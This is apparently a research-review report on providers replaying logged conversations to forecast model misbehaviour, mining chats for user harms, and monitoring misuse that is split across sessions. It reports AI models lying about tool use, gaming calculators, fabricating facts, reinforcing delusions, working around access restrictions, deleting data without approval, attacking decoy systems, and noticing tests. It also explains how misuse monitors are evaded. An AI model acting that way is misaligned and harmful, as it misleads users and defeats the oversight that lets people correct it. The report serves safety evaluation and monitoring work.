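| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. For fabricated facts, though, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the simulation.

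Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption (p = 0.66), though it was closer in 11. It did better where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will have them. The simple assumption also depends on interaction data, because OpenAI has to grade real conversations with the old model to learn its rate.

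OpenAI's best-known figure for the method is 92 percent accuracy in predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It comes from 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Only four of the cases are forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the researchers calculated the other nine retrospectively for earlier releases. Three of the 13 concern extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and so gave no prediction. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation is probably better, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence.

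There is even less evidence that a replay can discover new failures. The audit would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, but the researchers established this after the release, and it is the only new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT over the period. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, and it was too low by a factor of 21.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model in the simulation and in ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since fixed. Using GPT-5.2's older conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own contributed much less to the errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest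 error would have been about 2.5.

The researchers drew conversations from a long period but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, possibly in part because ChatGPT's standing instructions changed. A provider may still need only a few weeks of logs for this kind of test, much as Meta got better results from training on recent prompts.

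Replays also rarely looked like tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Its reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.007 percent of replays and 0.018 percent of real conversations, compared with 26.8 percent of tests designed to provoke scheming.

### What private conversations add

Outside evaluators, such as academics and government institutes, generally cannot run these replays on a provider's logs, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by repeating the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

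Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day and the true rate of some misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000, or 10,000 bad answers a day. A forecast based on private data, off by the average factor of 1.75, would be either about 5,700 or 17,500. One based on public data, off by the average factor of 2.44, would be either about 4,100 or 24,400. Because these are average errors, some forecasts are much worse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 for forecasts based on private data, slightly lower than the average.

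From either forecast, a developer could tell that the problem affects roughly one answer in 10,000 rather than one in 100. The extra precision matters more for deciding whether a new model is an improvement, because rates often change by less than a factor of two between releases. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The nearest equivalent figure for private data is 74 percent (20 of 27 comparisons), but it covers only disallowed content.

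Some of the gap may come from the smaller number of WildChat conversations, but most of it probably comes from changes in how people use AI. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that about two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting. Predictions from WildChat were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Raw errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. A few counts near zero may have greatly inflated that ratio, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. But predictions for the six were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance.

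When GPT-5.1 answered prompts from WildChat, it showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations were with much earlier models. An outsider with access to GPT-5.1 could perhaps have found this new failure without any private data.

Outsiders usually also lack the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone gives the grader little evidence that the model's reasoning was uncertain.

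Without private data, nobody would know how far to trust the public forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's error only because they had OpenAI's real rates to compare it with. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' products. Williams and colleagues have urged other developers to run the same check.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, with limited access to information about training, tests and the company's internal use of its models. Three other organizations have similar agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the arrangement but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The first assessments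 concentrate on training and internal use, so they will do little to give evaluators access to customers' conversations.

### How many conversations it takes

If a misbehaviour occurs in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ replayed messages is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For this chance to reach 95 percent, $n$ has to be about $3/p$. OpenAI's lower limit in these experiments was one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A developer would have to replay about 600,000 messages to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour this rare even once. With 200,000 messages, the chance is only 63 percent.

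Estimating a rate takes more data than finding a single case. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a developer who replays 200,000 messages should expect 20 cases, but the count will usually fall anywhere from 12 to 29 by chance. Even if the simulation were perfect, the forecast would therefore usually fall anywhere from 6 to 14.5 per 100,000. Having the model answer each conversation many times would produce more answers without adding new situations.

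Like a misuse classifier, a grader is also less precise when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce about 20 false positives for each real case of a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages.

Catastrophic failures may be far rarer than this. If a failure occurs once in ten million messages, a run of one million has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it would take 30 million messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for the bias this introduces. That would help with rare failures in familiar situations. For failures in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to make the model fail.

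### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what the tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and those files, programs and services may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

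OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared each real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

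This method needs much more than the text of a chat. OpenAI could use only tasks for which it still had the full state of the code, and few outside customers would be happy to let a supplier keep a copy of their code.

The company has since used such replays to compare new agents with old ones. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. However, the prediction was not a pure forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same card, OpenAI reports that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

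For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. That difference is too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so test awareness probably does not explain the improvement.

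Some of the drop in flags could come from Astra writing down less of what it is doing, rather than misbehaving less. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

Replays with simulated tools are also easier to recognize than replayed chats. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for the real ones 42.6 percent of the time, a little below the earlier result. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that inconsistent tool responses can expose even a replay based on real conversations, and that each generation of models is better at noticing them.

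### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can also build tests from individual failures they have seen in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model kept trying where earlier models had given up, and sometimes worked around restrictions on what it could access or publish. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

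OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. With these safeguards in place, it then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

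OpenAI published no counts for this replay, and a model does not necessarily misbehave again in the same situation. The company also says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. Its account is most convincing in showing that the failures were visible only because staff were using the model under monitoring, and that OpenAI could reconstruct them only because it had kept records of whole runs.

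Smaller failures can become tests in the same way. OpenAI keeps a set of ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, and has each new model answer them. It measures how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. According to OpenAI, Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. The error rates are a poor guide to how often the models make errors in ordinary use, because the set contains only conversations that went wrong.

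Tests based on real incidents can still look like tests. After a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI planted decoys near extremely hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none. But Astra often reasoned about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, and OpenAI regards the result as limited evidence about other tasks.

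### New uses and users who answer back

A replay contains only what people asked of an earlier model. People give a more capable model different work, and a new tool or a change to the product can also change what they ask for. Conversations with models that soon stopped working on a task would have been a poor guide to an agent that can work for days. Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5 models that were fairly similar to one another, so their results do not show how well the method would work after a large jump in ability.

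The replay also stops after one answer, so it can miss harms that develop as a user and model respond to each other over many exchanges. A sycophantic model, for instance, may seem merely friendly in its first reply but harm the user by agreeing with them for weeks. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. Still, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as the simulation had predicted. The missing later turns might be part of the reason, although the study cannot separate their effect from that of the simulation's other flaws.

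To simulate longer conversations, a developer would need a model to play the user, and models are not very good at this. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* (2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which 451 people and 31 simulated users worked through the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, and the service agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. A second study used 2,790 chats in which an AI agent tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to real people. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1 percent of real replies resisted the sale, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. A developer who tested a pushy or flattering model on such simulated users would probably underestimate how often real people object.

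## Finding harms to users in large collections of conversations

Replays and scripted tests measure how a model answers, so providers search their stored conversations in bulk to learn which users come to harm and how. Language models do nearly all the reading, and staff see counts and summaries. These searches have found that a small share of users confide suicidal plans to a chatbot, lose touch with reality while talking to it, or let it make their decisions. Providers have retrained models in response. There is good evidence that the newer models answer better, but much less evidence that users are better off.

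### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this work. A model first reads each conversation and notes a few features, including a short statement of the topic that leaves out personal details. A question about a lease might become "advice on recovering a rental deposit". A second model turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into $k$ clusters, trying to make this sum as small as possible:

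$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_j$ is the average embedding in cluster $C_j$. The algorithm assigns each conversation to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats.

Clio next discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without personal details. Another model grades the summaries for privacy, and Clio removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Staff can browse the remaining clusters, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones.

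In 2024 Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics were already known. Clio put them in the right category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing, though invented chats are probably tidier than real ones. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. However, Clio has no formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result can reveal about one person. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

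The rule against small clusters protects privacy but also hides rare harms, because one person in an unusual crisis will not form a cluster. Anthropic drops this rule and the final privacy audit when it uses Clio to investigate misuse. In those investigations, a few authorized staff can trace results to accounts. Anthropic's published study of ordinary use left out business customers and anyone with a zero-retention agreement.

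Clio originally looked for whatever patterns the data contained. In later work, Anthropic's researchers have often started with a particular harm. They have a model score every conversation for that harm to measure how frequently it occurs, and then cluster the flagged conversations to see what they have in common.

### Counting rare harms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that another 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time, so these shares come to roughly 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, with some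 overlap.

Such small shares are hard to measure. If $p$ is the true share of messages with some sign of distress, $s$ is the classifier's recall and $f$ is the share of other messages that it flags by mistake, the share it flags is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that were the true share, and a classifier caught 80 percent of those messages but also flagged one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 0.018 percent of all messages, nearly double the true share. A provider can correct for this if it knows both rates, but people have to read many messages to estimate them well. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but published neither rate with its estimates.

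The counts also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress, since some people in any very large group will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week. To find harm that a chatbot may be contributing to, researchers have to look at its answers as well as the user's condition.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for ones that could disempower a user by leaving them with false beliefs, replacing their moral judgments with Claude's, or leading them to act against their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of these three risks.

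Distortion of beliefs was the most common kind of severe disempowerment potential, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly assured users that they were the target of a surveillance plot and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, it confirmed that a user was a prophet or a god. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those on software development.

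The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. But in 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that seemed at odds with their own values. Many had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

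The study is good evidence that these patterns exist and are concentrated in personal topics, and weaker evidence of exactly how common they are. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases, which are very rare. The screening step also missed a little over 10 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

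Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know whether the problem was growing, but Anthropic had already deleted most older chats. So they used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. But people who rate answers are not typical users, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude had become worse, users had become more open about their troubles, or different kinds of people were leaving ratings.

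In the same records, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. The thumbs-up rate was also above average for conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average for those with signs that the user had done something they regretted. A provider that relied on ratings to find harm would therefore miss users who had been misled and hadn't noticed.

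### From a finding to a changed model

OpenAI retrained GPT-5 on the problems it had counted. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing model answers and rating the safety of real ones. OpenAI then compared the October 2025 version with earlier models in three ways:

| | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers on hard cases, judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers on an automated hard test |
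|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated test shows the largest gain for psychosis and mania, where poor answers fell from 73 to 8 percent, or by 89 percent. Clinicians found a fall of only 39 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5. But the automated grader probably rates the model too favorably, because OpenAI trained the model to follow the same written guidelines that the grader applies. The clinicians' ratings are imperfect too, since they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of answers.

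The fall seen in real use is the best evidence here that studying conversations led to better answers. But OpenAI measured it with its own classifiers, which assessed ChatGPT's answers rather than what happened to the people who read them.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the difficult tests it runs before each release. Even with these tests in place, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in real use more than twice as often as GPT-5.2.

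Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes in more detail how one finding led to a change in training. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering out repeat users. About 6 percent of these asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. A classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, which it could only have learned from data from real use.

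The conversations also suggested that pushback from users was a cause of sycophancy. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Across all the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of those with pushback and 9 percent of those without. For training, Anthropic took only the patterns of pushback from users. It wrote artificial scenarios that imitated them, had Claude produce two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles.

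To test the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as though the earlier answers were their own. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in the other areas of personal guidance. The effect of the new scenarios may have extended to those areas, or the model may have improved for unrelated reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot separate the two explanations, though it could do so by training a second copy of the model without the new scenarios.

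Real conversations can also reveal differences between models that invented messages do not. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single invented messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6 percent. When the two models took over real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which older models had handled badly, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 91 percent.

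In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time, even though it did very well in simulated conversations. Anthropic thinks this is probably because it had trained Opus 4.5 to push back less, after finding that pushback could feel excessive to users. The conversations in both tests came from people who had clicked the feedback button, so they are not a random sample.

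Outside researchers have also found that newer models behave better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study involving researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The improvement is therefore unlikely to exist only in the companies' own tests. These findings do not show how much of the improvement came from studying users' conversations, because the models also changed in many other ways.

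### Harms that take weeks to appear

Asking a chatbot for comfort on a bad evening may be harmless. If the same person asks every night for two months and stops seeing friends, each conversation may look much like the first. A provider has to connect one person's conversations over time to notice the change. Anthropic's privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could detect dependence only when a user revealed it within one conversation.

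In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. They tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and fitted a line to each person's daily rate of such signs. The rate was flat or falling for most users but rose for a small group. Most of these users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all conversations would hide both of these small groups.

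This part of the study did not require keeping the text. Classifiers labelled each conversation, and the researchers stored only the labels, linked to an internal user number. This method works for harms that researchers have defined in advance. Sharma and colleagues needed the text of old conversations because they were applying categories that nobody had thought of when those conversations took place.

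Tracking users could not show whether ChatGPT caused the changes, so the researchers also ran a randomized trial. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voice personalities, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized less. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

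Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have used it more, rather than heavy use making people lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the average change would have happened anyway. OpenAI's October 2025 guidelines on emotional reliance built on its earlier work in this area, but the trial did not test those guidelines.

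Missing a gradual change can have severe consequences. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found that the suicidal thoughts her daughter had discussed with ChatGPT had escalated.

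OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a model writes when a conversation contains signs of a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT can consult these notes in a later conversation if a request would look harmless without them. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but does not say how long.

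In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates or any results from real use. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal or dangerous in later conversations.

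### What outsiders can check

Providers decide which findings to publish. In late 2026 an OpenAI employee gave The New York Times an unpublished internal document. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), the document showed that about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, almost half of them about conflicts with other people. It warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice could make matters worse by inflaming users' emotions, and that ChatGPT gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner would love them again.

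The 15 percent figure looks much higher than Anthropic's 6 percent, but the companies may define advice differently, and outsiders cannot check without access to the conversations. OpenAI had already responded publicly to some of the problems described in the leaked document. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15% de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* describes MentalHealthBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 with help from more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists. The test covers problems such as giving advice before asking for enough information.

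Without access to conversations, outside researchers mostly write their own test cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports on a February 2026 study, led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, which found that OpenAI's health service showed crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts that posed as teenagers and found that it reliably offered crisis resources and held firm under pressure. These tests, like the providers' own scripted ones, do not show how often safeguards fail in real use.

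*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of real chat logs from delusional users, in which chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs. This agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's traffic. But the analysis cannot show how common such conversations are, because the people in it were already known to be delusional.

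Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Those records could show how a crisis developed over months, which scripted tests cannot. But a dead user cannot consent, and the conversations may contain private details about other people. Researchers would also need a comparison group of living users, or they could easily mistake something common in ordinary chats for a warning sign. Anthropic has taken a smaller step by publishing the grading instructions from its disempowerment study. Other providers can now run the same measurement on their own conversations, although outsiders would still have to trust the results.

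## Detecting misuse that is spread over many requests

Providers also search their records for people who use a model to harm others. A safety classifier can often catch someone who asks outright for malware. But a harmful project can consist of requests that each look ordinary, and a monitor can detect it only by examining several requests together. In simulated tests, monitors that combined a user's requests caught far more misuse than monitors that judged each session separately. They also flagged some harmless users, and because misusers are rare, most people flagged in real use would probably be innocent.

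### How ordinary requests add up

A phishing scam, which tricks people into giving away their passwords, needs a login page, an email asking people to log in and somewhere to host the page. Web developers ask for help with all of these every day. If a scammer and a developer ask for a login page in the same words, even the best classifier has to treat them alike if it reads only that request, because any difference is in what else each person has asked for.

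Providers give other examples. Anthropic mentions people who try many versions of the same jailbreak, and OpenAI mentions accounts that work together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the theft of a customer's login credentials, which is hard to spot without knowing what the account's normal traffic looks like.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder misuse is to detect when it is split into smaller requests. They started with two sets of questions, mostly about biology, one that well-guarded models refuse and one that they willingly answer. They had a model break the questions in both sets into smaller ones, and a detector then had to tell which set each smaller question came from.

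They scored the detectors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{harmful}) > s(\text{harmless})\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the small questions. After the researchers trained it on similar examples, it reached 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the small questions.

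### One request, one session or a whole history

Monitors differ in how much they can see, and therefore in what the provider has to store:

| What the monitor reads | What the provider must keep after answering | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Nothing | A purpose that only earlier requests reveal |
| One session | Often nothing | A project that continues in a new session |
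| One user's history | Earlier requests, or a record made from them | A project that involves several accounts |

A session monitor can often read a conversation's earlier turns even under zero data retention, because many API customers' software resends the whole conversation with each new message.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of a session monitor on simulated transcripts of agents at work. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into parts within one session. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these transcripts from harmless sessions with an AUC of 0.95.

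The monitors' timing was much worse, and poor in every case. The researchers counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent achieved the user's goal, typically a span of about ten messages. A late flag can still help a provider ban the account, but the provider cannot undo a theft of data.

### Choosing what to remember

Reading a user's entire history with every new request would be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to keep only part of it. The simplest is to keep the most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when a large share of a user's requests were harmful. When harmful requests were rarer, the early evidence had often been discarded before the later evidence arrived.

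Keeping the most suspicious requests instead gave better results. A classifier scores each request, and a buffer holds the user's 30 highest-scoring ones, whatever their age. A model then reads the whole buffer and judges the user. In the tests, each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 requests.

With Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained version of Llama Guard, a much smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but better at connecting them, so a stored history is of limited use without a model that can reason about it. Even with the buffer, false positives increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

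Keeping everything may be worse than keeping a good selection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over 20 to 40 sessions, and on 14 harmless histories designed to look suspicious. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The monitor that read one session at a time caught 14 attacks and raised 9 false alarms. The one that read the full log caught 13 and raised 7, and the one that read a selection of 50 items caught 19 and raised 3.

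The full log never took up more than 15 percent of the text that the model could read at once, so lack of space does not explain its poor result. More likely, the many ordinary sessions made the few suspicious ones harder for the model to detect. The gap between 13 and 19 attacks could still be due to chance. The single-session monitor was also at a disadvantage, because Azarafrooz had revised the attacks specifically so that it would not flag individual sessions. It had caught all 26 of the original attacks.

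### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, take a different approach, which is to track what a user has obtained from the model. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a model reads the answers the user received and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). This gives a vector, or list, of yes-or-no values for the session. Magnet then combines the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ from a user's $n$ sessions:

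$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so a component is present in the user's record $V$ if it was present in any session. A simplified record for phishing might look like this:

| | Login form | Password-reset email | Code for sending email | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 (a recipe) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
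| Session 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **User's record** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Magnet flags a user whose record contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack. If the threshold were three out of four components, it would flag this user after the fourth session. The second login form adds nothing to the record, and neither would any number of recipes.

Magnet does not use the user's prompts, because people can lie about why they want something, while the answers show what they got. But an honest web developer could have the same record as someone misusing the model. Isak and Dressman suggest assessing intent separately and considering it alongside the record.

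They tested Magnet against two other detectors on 336 scenarios. They describe the set as balanced but do not give the exact split. If half the scenarios were misuse, their published percentages correspond to these whole numbers:

| Detector | Misuse caught, of 168 | Harmless flagged, of 168 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
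| User's 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | about 95.5% | 84.0% |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet caught only five more cases than the detector that kept 20 messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its lead was wider on a separate sample of 100 attacks, where it caught 73 percent and the other detector caught 59 percent.

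A provider using Magnet could delete the text of a session once it had filled in the vector. That would be less intrusive than keeping every conversation, although the vector is also sensitive, because it lists what someone has obtained towards a possible crime. OpenAI already keeps one kind of derived record, safety summaries about users at serious risk, and it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

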